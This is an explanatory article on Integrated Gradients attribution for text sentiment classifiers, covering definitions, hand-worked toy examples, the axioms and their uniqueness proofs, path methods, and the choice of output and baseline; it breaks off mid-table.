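# Integrated Gradients for Text Sentiment Models: Definition, Interpolation Steps and Normalisation

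## What a sentiment classifier computes and what attribution asks

Integrated Gradients divides a neural network's output among the parts of its input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) gave the method its standard form in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on networks for images, text and chemistry. It is often used on sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive or negative. The method gives each word a signed number, and software shades the text according to these numbers. Seldon's tutorial *Integrated gradients for text classification on the IMDB dataset* uses green for words that raised the probability of the predicted class and pink for words that lowered it.

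### From words to a probability

A tokeniser, a small program that runs before the network, cuts a review into tokens, the units of text that the model reads. In the four-word review "warm funny but slow", each word becomes one token. Many models use word pieces instead, so a rare word can become two or more tokens, and a method that scores tokens then gives that word several scores. The Seldon tutorial instead keeps a vocabulary of 10,000 words, replaces any other word with a single "unknown" token, and cuts or pads every review to 100 tokens.

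The network looks up each token in a table and takes out its embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token from then on. Nobody writes these numbers by hand; training adjusts them together with the rest of the network. Seldon's embeddings have 50 numbers each, so a review enters the network as 100 × 50 = 5,000 numbers. For an example small enough to check on paper, suppose that each embedding has just two numbers, u and v:

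| Token | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| warm | 1.2 | 0 |
| funny | 1.6 | 0 |
| but | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| slow | 0 | 1.0 |

In a real network, layers of arithmetic now mix the tokens with one another, which is how "not" can change the effect of a later "good". The toy model skips all that and ignores word order. It adds up the four embeddings, which gives totals of U = 3.2 and V = 1.5, and computes

z = 4 × min(U, 1) − 2 × V

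U represents praise and stops increasing once it reaches 1, while V represents complaint and has no upper limit. For this review, z = 4 × 1 − 2 × 1.5 = 1.

The number z is a logit, the model's raw score for a class (here "positive"). The sigmoid function converts it to a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^−z). A logit of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, a logit of 5 becomes 0.993, and the toy model's logit of 1 becomes 0.73.

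Classifiers often compute one logit per class and use a softmax instead of a sigmoid. The softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a word that adds the same amount to every logit has no effect. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) shows this algebraically. With two classes, the softmax probability of "positive" is the sigmoid of the positive logit minus the negative one.

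### Gradients, and why they belong to embeddings

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when one input number changes and all the others stay fixed. Raising the v of "slow" from 1.00 to 1.01 lowers the toy model's logit from 1.00 to 0.98, so the gradient of the logit with respect to that number is −0.02 / 0.01 = −2. Training a network requires gradients, so standard software already computes them for all the inputs in a single backward pass.

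Gradient methods for text work on embeddings because words can't change by small amounts. A word can only be replaced or removed. Token ids don't help, since ids 412 and 413 may belong to unrelated words. An embedding coordinate, however, can take any value, and the output changes gradually as it moves. In the notation of *GrAInS* (2025), a paper on steering language models, the gradient for token j is ∂f(x)/∂x_j, where x_j is the token's embedding and f(x) is the chosen output. This gradient is a vector with one number for each coordinate. A slightly changed embedding usually matches no word in the vocabulary, and *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) proposes a variant of integrated gradients to address this problem.

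### How much did each token contribute, compared with what?

An attribution is the signed share of a model's output that a method assigns to one part of the input. Sundararajan and colleagues define the attributions for a network F and an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) relative to a second input, the baseline x′. The attributions form a list (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction F(x) relative to x′.

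Attribution needs a baseline. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) argues that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause. We can't say how much "slow" contributed until we choose what replaces it, whether that is a neutral word, the word "brisk", or nothing. For text, the paper suggests all-zero embeddings, one of several baselines in use. Zeros are convenient in the toy model because they give a logit of 0 and a probability of one half. Attribution then has to divide a rise of 1, from logit 0 to logit 1, among four tokens.

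For a linear model, the answer is uncontroversial. Without its ceiling, the toy model is linear, with z = 4U − 2V, and each token adds 4u − 2v to the logit whatever the other tokens are. "Warm" contributes 4.8, "funny" 6.4, "but" 0.6 and "slow" −2, for a new logit of 9.8. Analysts have long read linear models this way, multiplying each coefficient by the value of its feature. A linear model's gradient equals its coefficients at every input, which suggests computing a nonlinear network's gradient at the actual text and using it as if it were the coefficients.

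This recipe is called gradient times input. It multiplies each coordinate of a token's embedding by its gradient, then adds up the products to get one score for the token. Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) describe the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would respond if the input went to zero. The formula therefore has a comparison with zero built in, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) state explicitly in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. The scores take little compute. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that researchers who study the inner workings of language models rediscovered the method under the name attribution patching, and that it is equivalent to Integrated Gradients with a single step.

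### Where the gradient fails

The standard counterexample in the 2017 paper has one variable:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a common building block of neural networks that keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. For the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from f(0) = 1 − ReLU(1) = 0 to f(2) = 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1. Only x changed, so the whole increase should be attributed to x. But f stops rising at x = 1, so its gradient at x = 2 is 0, and gradient times input gives x an attribution of 2 × 0 = 0.

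Sundararajan and colleagues treat this as a violation of a basic requirement they call sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. The failure comes from saturation, where the output flattens and stops responding to a feature that changed it earlier on the path from the baseline to the input.

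The ceiling in the toy model is the same function, since min(U, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − U). With U at 3.2 the review is far past the bend, so the gradient is 0 for every u and −2 for every v. The last column of the table shows what happens to the logit when a single token's embedding goes to zero:

| Token | Gradient times input | Change in logit without this token |
|---|---|---|
| warm | 0 | 0 |
| funny | 0 | 0 |
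| but | −1 | +1 |
| slow | −2 | +2 |

A reader of these scores would conclude that nothing in the review supports the positive classification. The scores add up to −3, while the logit they should explain is +1. Deleting words one at a time leads to the same conclusion, because either "warm" or "funny" alone is enough to reach the ceiling. Deleting both lowers the logit to −1.4 and the probability from 0.73 to 0.20, which reverses the classification. Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) use a similar two-input network to show that gradients and one-at-a-time deletion share this problem. Reviews often contain redundant praise, so the case is not unusual.

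Gradient times input can also overshoot. The same paper gives another example, a single unit that computes ReLU(x − 10). Just below x = 10, the output and the score are both 0. At x = 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but the gradient has jumped to 1, so the score is 10.01. A contribution of −10 from the constant inside the unit offsets the extra 10, but shading the words of a text cannot show a constant's contribution.

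The sigmoid also has flat regions. Its slope is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of one half and under 0.007 at 0.993. Every gradient of the probability is therefore small when a prediction is confident, even if the logit is linear in the words. In an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text token by token, the gates that control memory use the same kind of curve. They have almost no gradient at high or low values, though Shrikumar and colleagues noted in 2016 that such values can be very significant.

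Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, found saturation in trained networks as well as in small examples. They took thirty random photographs, scaled the brightness of each from zero up to its real value, and recorded an image classifier's score for its top class. The score flattened out for every photograph, and for most of them it did so by the time brightness reached a fifth of its real value. The raw scores before the softmax flattened too, so the softmax was not the only cause. They also scaled the word embeddings of an LSTM that predicts the next word, using twenty passages of ten words. Its scores had also flattened by the time the embeddings reached full strength.

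Given the opening words "the shareholders claimed more", a language model assigns a probability of 0.5307 to "than" as the next word. The gradient scores of the four words are all tiny, totalling 0.0031, and "more" gets −0.0009. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual text, gives "more" 0.6609, and its four scores total 0.5322. The second result fits English usage better, since "than" often follows "more". However, this is a single example chosen by the method's inventors, and the model predicts words, not sentiment.

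The gradient can be misleading, and the conditions that make it so are common in trained networks. The evidence is mixed on whether Integrated Gradients does better on actual sentiment models. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) compared methods by faithfulness, meaning how well their scores reflect what the model used. Integrated Gradients performed about as well as the alternatives on most of the paper's datasets, but significantly worse for an LSTM on film reviews.

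### The datasets and models in the published tests

Tests of attribution on sentiment repeatedly use the same few collections of English film reviews. The sizes below come from Sanyal and Ren.

- SST-2 is the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank: single sentences, with 6,920 for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing.
- IMDB holds 50,000 whole reviews, half for training and half for testing.
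- Rotten Tomatoes holds 5,331 positive and 5,331 negative sentences.

Crowd workers labelled the Treebank. According to *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding* (2022), they rated words and phrases as well as whole sentences, on a scale from 1 to 25, so the Treebank is useful for checking word scores against human judgement. The Treebank and Rotten Tomatoes both draw on sentences that Pang and Lee published in 2005, so a result that holds on both is weaker confirmation than one that holds on two unrelated datasets.

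Four models come up again and again.

- An LSTM (long short-term memory network, 1997) reads tokens in order and carries a running memory; a BiLSTM does so in both directions.
- BERT is a transformer, a network whose layers let every token draw on every other, so that a word's representation depends on the words to its left and right.
- DistilBERT is a smaller and faster BERT that keeps much of its performance.
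- RoBERTa is BERT with an improved training recipe.

The three transformers learn first from large amounts of general text and then from labelled reviews. *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding* reports that a public DistilBERT trained this way for SST-2 classifies 92.4% of that dataset correctly.

Most published tests on sentiment use these older models, judging by examples, since no survey seems to have counted them. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) used an LSTM and BERT, *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) used BERT and DistilBERT, and *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) also used BERT-type transformers. As recently as April 2026, *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) ran its comparison on DistilBERT and SST-2, despite its title.

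Models that generate text are an exception because they have no separate output for "positive". They answer a prompt with a label word, and the attribution explains that word's score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested Integrated Gradients and other methods on two such models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, with IMDB and SST-2 among their datasets. They note that their own gradient-based method needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only if the developer has released the weights. The same limit applies to Integrated Gradients.

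## The definition of Integrated Gradients, with a sentence worked by hand

A gradient computed at the finished review carries no trace of a rise that ended earlier, which is why both words of praise in "warm funny but slow" scored zero. Integrated Gradients computes the gradient at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the results. For input coordinate i, Sundararajan and colleagues define

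IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the chosen output, x the input and x′ the baseline. The variable α sets the position of the point x′ + α(x − x′) on the line from the baseline to the input. The point is the baseline at α = 0 and the actual text at α = 1, and at α = 0.5 every embedding coordinate is halfway between the two. The fraction is the gradient of the output with respect to coordinate i at that point. Since α covers an interval of length 1, the integral is the average gradient along the line. The factor in front, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is the coordinate's change from the baseline to the input. An attribution is therefore this change times the average gradient, so a coordinate that equals its baseline value always scores 0. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points.

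With a zero baseline, gradient times input has the same form as Integrated Gradients but uses the slope at the end of the line instead of the average. In "warm funny but slow", the praise total U grows as 3.2α and reaches its ceiling of 1 at α = 0.3125. The gradient for every u is 4 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so its average is 4 × 0.3125 = 1.25. The gradient for every v is −2 throughout. With Integrated Gradients, "warm" scores 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5, "funny" 2.0, "but" 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and "slow" −2. These add up to 1, which equals the rise in the logit. With gradient times input, "warm" and "funny" would both score 0, because the gradient for u is 0 at the end of the line.

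### A sentence worked by hand

The second example is the four-token review "dull plot superb acting". The model multiplies the two numbers in each embedding by the weights 2 and 1, then adds the products to get a logit. The output to explain is the probability of "positive", which is the sigmoid of that logit. There is no ceiling this time, so any flattening comes from the sigmoid alone.

"Superb", with the embedding (2, 1), adds 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 to the logit. "Dull" adds −2, "plot" 0 and "acting" 1, for a total of 4. With all-zero embeddings as the baseline, the logit starts at 0 and the probability at 0.5. On the way to the full text the logit is 4α:

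| α | Logit | Probability | Slope of the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

Dividing the rise in probability by the rise in the logit gives the exact average slope along the line, 0.482 / 4 = 0.1205. The gradient is twice the slope for a token's first coordinate and equal to the slope for its second. "Superb" therefore scores 2 × 2 × 0.1205 = 0.482 on its first coordinate and 1 × 1 × 0.1205 = 0.1205 on its second, or 0.603 in all.

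| Token | Embedding | Contribution to logit | Integrated Gradients | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | (−1, 0) | −2 | −0.241 | −0.035 |
| plot | (1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| superb | (2, 1) | 5 | 0.603 | 0.088 |
| acting | (1, −1) | 1 | 0.121 | 0.018 |
| Total | | 4 | 0.482 | 0.071 |

The Integrated Gradients column is off by 0.001 because of rounding. Gradient times input uses the slope at α = 1, where the sigmoid is nearly flat, and accounts for only 15% of the rise in probability.

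The two columns are still proportional to each other. Both have the same ratios as the logit contributions, −2 : 0 : 5 : 1, because this model's probability depends on the text only through one sum. If a program divided each column by its largest score before shading the words, the shading would be identical. The advantage of Integrated Gradients here is that its scores add up to the correct total. In "warm funny but slow" it also changes which words count, because the effect of the praise levels off and the effect of the complaint does not.

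The zero for "plot" comes from cancellation: its first coordinate scores +0.241 and its second −0.241.

### Why the scores add up

Completeness means that the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, give a proof in a few lines. Write g(α) for the output at position α on the line, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). As α grows, each coordinate moves at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

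g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the sum of the IGᵢ, so Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′).

The proof relies on the fundamental theorem of calculus, but neural networks have kinks where the gradient doesn't exist. Sundararajan and colleagues required only that F be continuous and that its kinks have zero total volume. In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) pointed out that this is too weak. Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so the integral of its slope is 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas proved completeness under two stronger conditions. The network must be Lipschitz, meaning that its steepness has a fixed limit, and it must have a gradient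 at almost every point on the line itself.

Common networks meet the Lipschitz condition, but the line can still run along a kink. The function max(x₁, x₂) has no gradient wherever x₁ = x₂, which is true at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A sentiment model could run into this if it took the maximum over raw embeddings and a review used the same word twice. Software would still print scores, using its own convention for ties. Such cases need an exact coincidence, though. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) show in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that when the line only crosses kinks, as it did at α = 0.3125 in "warm funny but slow", the scores equal the limit of the Integrated Gradients scores for smoothed versions of the model as the smoothing shrinks to zero.

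### The axioms

Adding up is only one of the properties that Sundararajan and colleagues wanted. They had looked for an experiment that could rank attribution methods and found none that they trusted. If deleting the top-scoring words barely changes a prediction, the scores may be wrong, the model may behave oddly, or the mutilated text may be unlike anything in its training data. So they wrote down conditions that any reasonable method should meet:

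- Sensitivity: the single-feature condition that gradient times input failed. A companion condition, usually called dummy, is that a feature with no effect on the function anywhere has an attribution of zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give equal outputs for every input have equal attributions, however different they are inside.
- Completeness: the sum proved above.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
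- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they have equal attributions.

Integrated Gradients has all of these properties, mostly for simple reasons. A feature without effect has a gradient of zero everywhere, so its attribution is zero. Gradients depend only on the function a network computes, so two networks that compute the same function give the same attributions. Derivatives and integrals both preserve weighted sums, so for a classifier with two logits, the attributions for "positive minus negative" are the positive logit's attributions minus the negative one's. Two symmetric features with matching values in the input and the baseline stay equal all along the line and have equal gradients there, so their attributions are equal.

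Sundararajan and colleagues derived sensitivity from completeness, but completeness alone would allow a method to attribute the whole change in output to features that equal their baseline values. The derivation works for Integrated Gradients because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ makes the attributions of those features zero, as Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) clarified in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*.

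Some well-known rivals to Integrated Gradients fail implementation invariance, including DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje proposed in 2017. DeepLIFT passes finite differences back through the layers instead of the gradients used in ordinary training. Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)). The inner parts differ only when x₁ is below 1, and there the outer ReLU turns both into 0, so the networks always give the same output. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT gives different scores for the two because finite differences don't obey the chain rule. This matters in practice if two training runs end with different weights but the same function, since a user would not want the explanations to differ.

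### Other paths and a problem from economics

The completeness proof never needed the line to be straight. Let γ(α) be any smooth route from baseline to input, and replace the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ with the coordinate's current speed γ′ᵢ(α). The attribution becomes

∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α)) / ∂xᵢ × γ′ᵢ(α) dα

and the total is still F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues call the methods of this form path methods. The endpoints fix the total, and the route fixes how the features share it. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with F = x₁x₂, a zero baseline and the input (1, 1). The attribution of x₁ is the area under the route inside the unit square, and that of x₂ is the area above it. A straight route splits the square in half. A route that bulges to one side still divides an area of 1, but unequally, although the two inputs play the same role.

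Path methods came from economics. In a cost-sharing problem, several participants have demands xᵢ, a function F gives the total cost of meeting them, and the problem is to decide how much each participant should pay. In the method Aumann and Shapley published in 1974, all demands grow in proportion from zero to their full size, and each participant pays the extra cost their own demand causes along the way. Sarpong and Commey show that the formula for this charge is the Integrated Gradients formula, with the baseline in place of zero demand.

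The best-known alternative adds the participants one at a time. Each pays the increase in cost at the moment of joining, averaged over all possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues call this method Shapley-Shubik, and most users of machine learning know it through the software SHAP. Every order is itself a path, one that moves a single feature at a time. For "dull plot superb acting", moving whole tokens gives:

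| Token | Straight line | Reading order | Reverse order | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | −0.241 | −0.381 | −0.016 | −0.216 |
| plot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| superb | 0.603 | 0.833 | 0.266 | 0.585 |
| acting | 0.121 | 0.029 | 0.231 | 0.112 |

Each of the four columns sums to 0.482, up to rounding. The word "acting" scores 0.029 in reading order, where it comes last and the sigmoid is almost flat, but 0.231 in reverse order, where it comes first. Averaging over all orders gives scores close to those from Integrated Gradients for this review.

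Integrated Gradients and Shapley-Shubik can also disagree. For F = min(x₁, x₂), with a zero baseline and the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, x₁ is the smaller of the two along the straight line from baseline to input. Only x₁ therefore has a non-zero gradient, and Integrated Gradients gives it the whole increase of 1. Shapley-Shubik gives each feature one half, because it averages over the two orders in which the features can be raised from zero, and whichever is raised second gets the whole increase. Sundararajan and colleagues, who gave this example, called a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Integrated Gradients credits only the feature that limits the output, whereas Shapley-Shubik credits both equally because both are needed. If a model needs both "funny" and "moving" before it predicts a positive review, a reader might reasonably want either answer.

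Sensitivity covers only inputs that differ from the baseline in one feature, and a real review differs from an all-zero baseline in nearly every feature. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes sensitivity as a guarantee that every feature on which the model depends has a non-zero attribution, which is a common misreading. The same example shows why this is wrong. The minimum depends on x₂, since setting x₂ to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0, yet Integrated Gradients gives x₂ an attribution of 0.

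### The uniqueness claim and its repairs

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies their axioms, apart from methods that average over several paths. They used a theorem from Eric Friedman's 2004 paper on cost sharing to argue that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They then offered a proof that only the straight-line path preserves symmetry. Both steps of the argument had gaps.

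Lundstrom and colleagues examined Friedman's assumptions. In his setting, the cost function is smooth, equals zero at zero demand and never falls as demand grows, and no participant pays a negative amount. A sentiment classifier breaks all of these conditions. ReLU adds kinks, the output at the baseline may be 0.5, "dull" lowers the probability of "positive", and negative scores are needed to show which words lower that probability.

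Without the ban on negative shares, the theorem fails, because paths that double back also satisfy the axioms. For the product x₁x₂, one such path goes from (0, 0) up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1), down to (1, 0) and back to (0, 0), then up and across to (1, 1) again. The attributions are 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. They total 1 as required, but x₂ has a negative score although raising it never lowers the product. No average of paths that only move forward could give x₂ a negative score here. Lundstrom and colleagues found the same gap in two uniqueness proofs that other researchers had published in 2020.

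They fix this by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as any feature moves from its baseline value towards its actual value. The methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the forward-moving path methods and their averages. The proof relies on the fact that a smooth network has limited slopes on a bounded set of inputs, so adding a steep enough linear function turns it into one that never falls. Friedman's theorem applies to the sum, and linearity allows the added function to be subtracted again. A further theorem extends the result to networks with ReLU and maximum units, as long as the paths don't run along kinks. The averages of path methods still include Shapley-Shubik.

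The symmetry axiom was meant to single out the straight line among individual paths. Lerma and Lucas noticed that it applies only when two features equal each other at the start of the path and again at the end. They constructed a path that satisfies the axiom but is straight only in those cases. They called the example artificial and saw no reason to give up straight lines because of it. For text, though, the axiom almost never applies, because two coordinates of a trained embedding are almost never exactly equal.

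Lundstrom and Razaviyayn closed the gap with other axioms. Their results say which conditions single out Integrated Gradients, and among which methods:

| Methods compared | Conditions that leave only Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| Single paths that only move forward | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All methods that use one baseline | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
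| All methods that use one baseline | Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity, with non-decreasing positivity added for ReLU networks |
| All methods that use one baseline, for smooth functions with a Taylor series | A rule for products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation |

Affine scale invariance means that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the attributions unchanged. This extends the symmetry argument to features with different baseline or input values, because rescaling can turn any baseline into all zeros and any input with no coordinate at its baseline value into all ones. After rescaling, every feature goes from 0 to 1, so symmetry requires a straight path, which stays straight when the rescaling is undone.

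When the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, proportionality requires each attribution to be proportional to the feature's value. This gives the token scores for "dull plot superb acting" without calculus. Multiplying each coordinate by its weight only changes the units, and the probability then depends only on the sum of the rescaled coordinates. The token scores must therefore be proportional to −2, 0, 5 and 1, and by completeness they add up to 0.482.

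Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one model is everywhere at least as steep in one feature as a second model is in one of its features, the first model's attribution per unit of change is at least as large as the second's. The rule for products of powers divides the output in proportion to the exponents. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a zero baseline and both inputs at 2, Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of the total to x₁, while Shapley-Shubik splits it evenly.

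These theorems give limited guidance on choosing a method. Sarpong and Commey object that each characterisation "fixes the attribution class and the path in advance". They are right about the path for the original argument and the table's first row, but the theorems in the other rows cover any rule that turns a model, an input and a single baseline into scores, whether or not it follows a path. Their objection about the class applies to all four results, none of which covers a method that averages over many baselines. The conditions also already assume much of the result. Proportionality is nearly the Integrated Gradients answer for a whole family of models, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks more natural for sharing costs than for explaining networks. They think it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists.

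In *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead fix a path first and require, among other things, that a feature's score depend only on its own gradient and speed along that path. Under their assumptions, the path integral is then the only possible rule, and only the choice of path remains open. They call completeness "necessary but not sufficient". *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) goes further, rejecting both completeness and sensitivity as too restrictive and keeping only linearity from the earlier lists.

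### What the axioms do not guarantee

A positive score for a feature does not imply that increasing the feature would raise the output further. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients. An example with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2, and take three models that all output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. The first model's output rises steadily, the second's reaches 1 by the halfway point and stays there, and the third's climbs to 2 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1. Completeness requires an attribution of 1 in all three cases, but increasing the feature slightly above 2 would raise the first model's output, leave the second's unchanged and lower the third's.

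Bilodeau and colleagues' general theorem covers any class of models flexible enough to bend in this way between the baseline and the input, including ordinary neural networks. For such a class, a user who sees only the scores can't be sure of doing better than a random guess at whether the output rises or falls near the input. A score of zero is equally unreliable as evidence that a feature has no effect. They cite a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values as a sign that certain eligibility rules made no difference to patients' survival.

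The plain gradient does better for small changes. For "warm funny but slow", it correctly showed that slightly stronger praise would leave the logit unchanged, but it didn't explain how the logit got from 0 to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the effect of a particular change by making it and running the model again. For a sentiment classifier, that usually means replacing or deleting a word and reading off the new probability.

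The theorem is a worst-case result, so scores may still be informative for the models that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight tabular and image datasets, but they did not test text. Their proof concerns small continuous changes to a feature, while people who read a shaded review mostly want to know about whole words.

Stability is also missing from the list. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that for networks with ReLU or maximum units, a tiny change in the input can cause a disproportionate change in the attributions. For example, if F = max(x₁, x₂) and the baseline is zero, x₁ gets the entire score of 1 at the input (1, 0.99). At (0.99, 1) the output is still 1, but x₂ gets all of it. Lundstrom and colleagues can also bound how fast the attributions change if the gradient changes only gradually.

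The scores also don't describe how words work together, a limit that Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion. Let x₁ stand for "not" and x₂ for "good", each 1 when present and 0 when absent, and let the logit be x₂ − 2x₁x₂. "Good" alone gives 1, "not" alone gives 0, and "not good" gives −1. For "not good", Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline scores "not" at −1 and "good" at 0. Shapley-Shubik gives the same scores. These scores don't show that "not" has no effect by itself, or that "good" would be positive without it.

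## Choosing the output to explain and the baseline

In Integrated Gradients, the user chooses the output F and the baseline x′. Software usually has a default for both, but changing either can change which word of a review scores highest.

### Probability, logit or difference of logits

Sundararajan and colleagues defined F as a function with values between 0 and 1, which suits a probability. Seldon's tutorial *Integrated gradients for transformers models* applies the method to DistilBERT and explains the probability of the predicted class, so the signs of the scores depend on the prediction. The model classifies one of the tutorial's sentences, which mixes "love" and "like" with "dislike", as negative, so "dislike" gets a positive score and "love" a negative one. With two classes the probabilities add up to 1, so the scores for "negative" are the scores for "positive" with their signs reversed.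 When shading words by score in many reviews, it is better to explain the same class in all of them, because otherwise green can mark praise in one review and complaint in another.

In "dull plot superb acting", each token's score for the logit is its contribution to the logit: −2, 0, 5 and 1. The scores for the probability are the same four numbers multiplied by 0.1205.

The two versions agree this well only because the logit's gradient is constant. By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability equals the gradient of the logit times p × (1 − p), the slope of the sigmoid. Explaining the probability therefore gives more weight to the points on the line where the sigmoid is steep. If every token affects the logit equally at all points, this weighting shrinks all scores by the same factor. In a nonlinear network some tokens have their effect early on the line and others late, and the weighting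 favours those that act where the sigmoid is steep. "Warm funny but slow" is a small example:

| Token | Logit explained | Probability explained |
|---|---|---|
| warm | 1.5 | 0.223 |
| funny | 2.0 | 0.297 |
| but | −0.5 | −0.047 |
| slow | −2.0 | −0.242 |
| Total | 1 | 0.231 |

The attributions for "funny" and "slow" cancel exactly in the logit column, but in the probability column the one for "funny" is more than a fifth larger in magnitude. This is because praise changes the logit only between α = 0 and α = 0.3125, where the sigmoid's slope averages 0.149. Complaint changes the logit along the whole line, including the part after α = 0.3125, where the slope averages 0.109.

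The difference between explaining the logit and explaining the probability is larger for confident predictions. Suppose a review's logit climbs steadily from 0 to 10. The probability rises from 0.5 to almost 1, reaching the halfway point of 0.75 when the logit is 1.1, at α = 0.11. Half of the probability's total attribution then comes from the first 11% of the line, where the embeddings are still close to the baseline and least like real text. Explaining the logit spreads the weight evenly, so it is the safer default for a classifier that is usually confident. The probability is the right output if someone uses the number itself, for instance by averaging probabilities over many reviews.

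A classifier with one logit per class offers a third possibility, the logit of a single class, and it can mislead. Suppose that "plot" adds 3 to both logits:

| Token | Positive logit | Negative logit | Positive minus negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| plot | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| superb | 2.5 | −2.5 | 5 |
| acting | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 1 | 4 |

"Plot" has the highest score for the positive logit but no effect on the probability, because it raises both logits equally. Explaining the difference between the logits removes this shared effect. With more than two classes, such as the five grades of the full Stanford Treebank, the log-odds log(p / (1 − p)) compares the chosen class with all the others together. With two classes, it equals the difference between the logits. For a language model that answers with a label word, the equivalent output is the logit of "positive"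 minus the logit of "negative", which cancels the effect of prompt words that make any answer more likely.

### What a neutral baseline scores

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues advised developers to check that the baseline's score is near zero, so that the attributions divide up the output itself and can be read without reference to the baseline. This works for an image classifier with a thousand classes, because an image without information should give each class a probability of about 0.001. In a two-class sentiment model, however, a neutral baseline gives a probability of 0.5, or a difference between the logits of 0. If the probability of "positive" is near 0, the model is classifying the baseline as strongly negative, and the attributions measure the distance from that. The advice therefore applies unchanged to the logit difference, but not to the probability.

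A baseline that looks neutral to a person may not be neutral for the model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, illustrate this with F(x) = x + 1, where the obvious baseline of 0 has an output of 1. The same problem arises in the toy sentiment model if a user replaces every word of "dull plot superb acting" with a padding token whose embedding is about (−0.173, 0). Each padding token adds −0.347 to the logit, so four of them bring the logit to −1.39 and the probability to 0.2.

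| Token | Logit, baseline 0 | Logit, baseline −1.39 | Probability, baseline 0.5 | Probability, baseline 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | −2 | −1.65 | −0.241 | −0.240 |
| plot | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.050 |
| superb | 5 | 5.35 | 0.603 | 0.776 |
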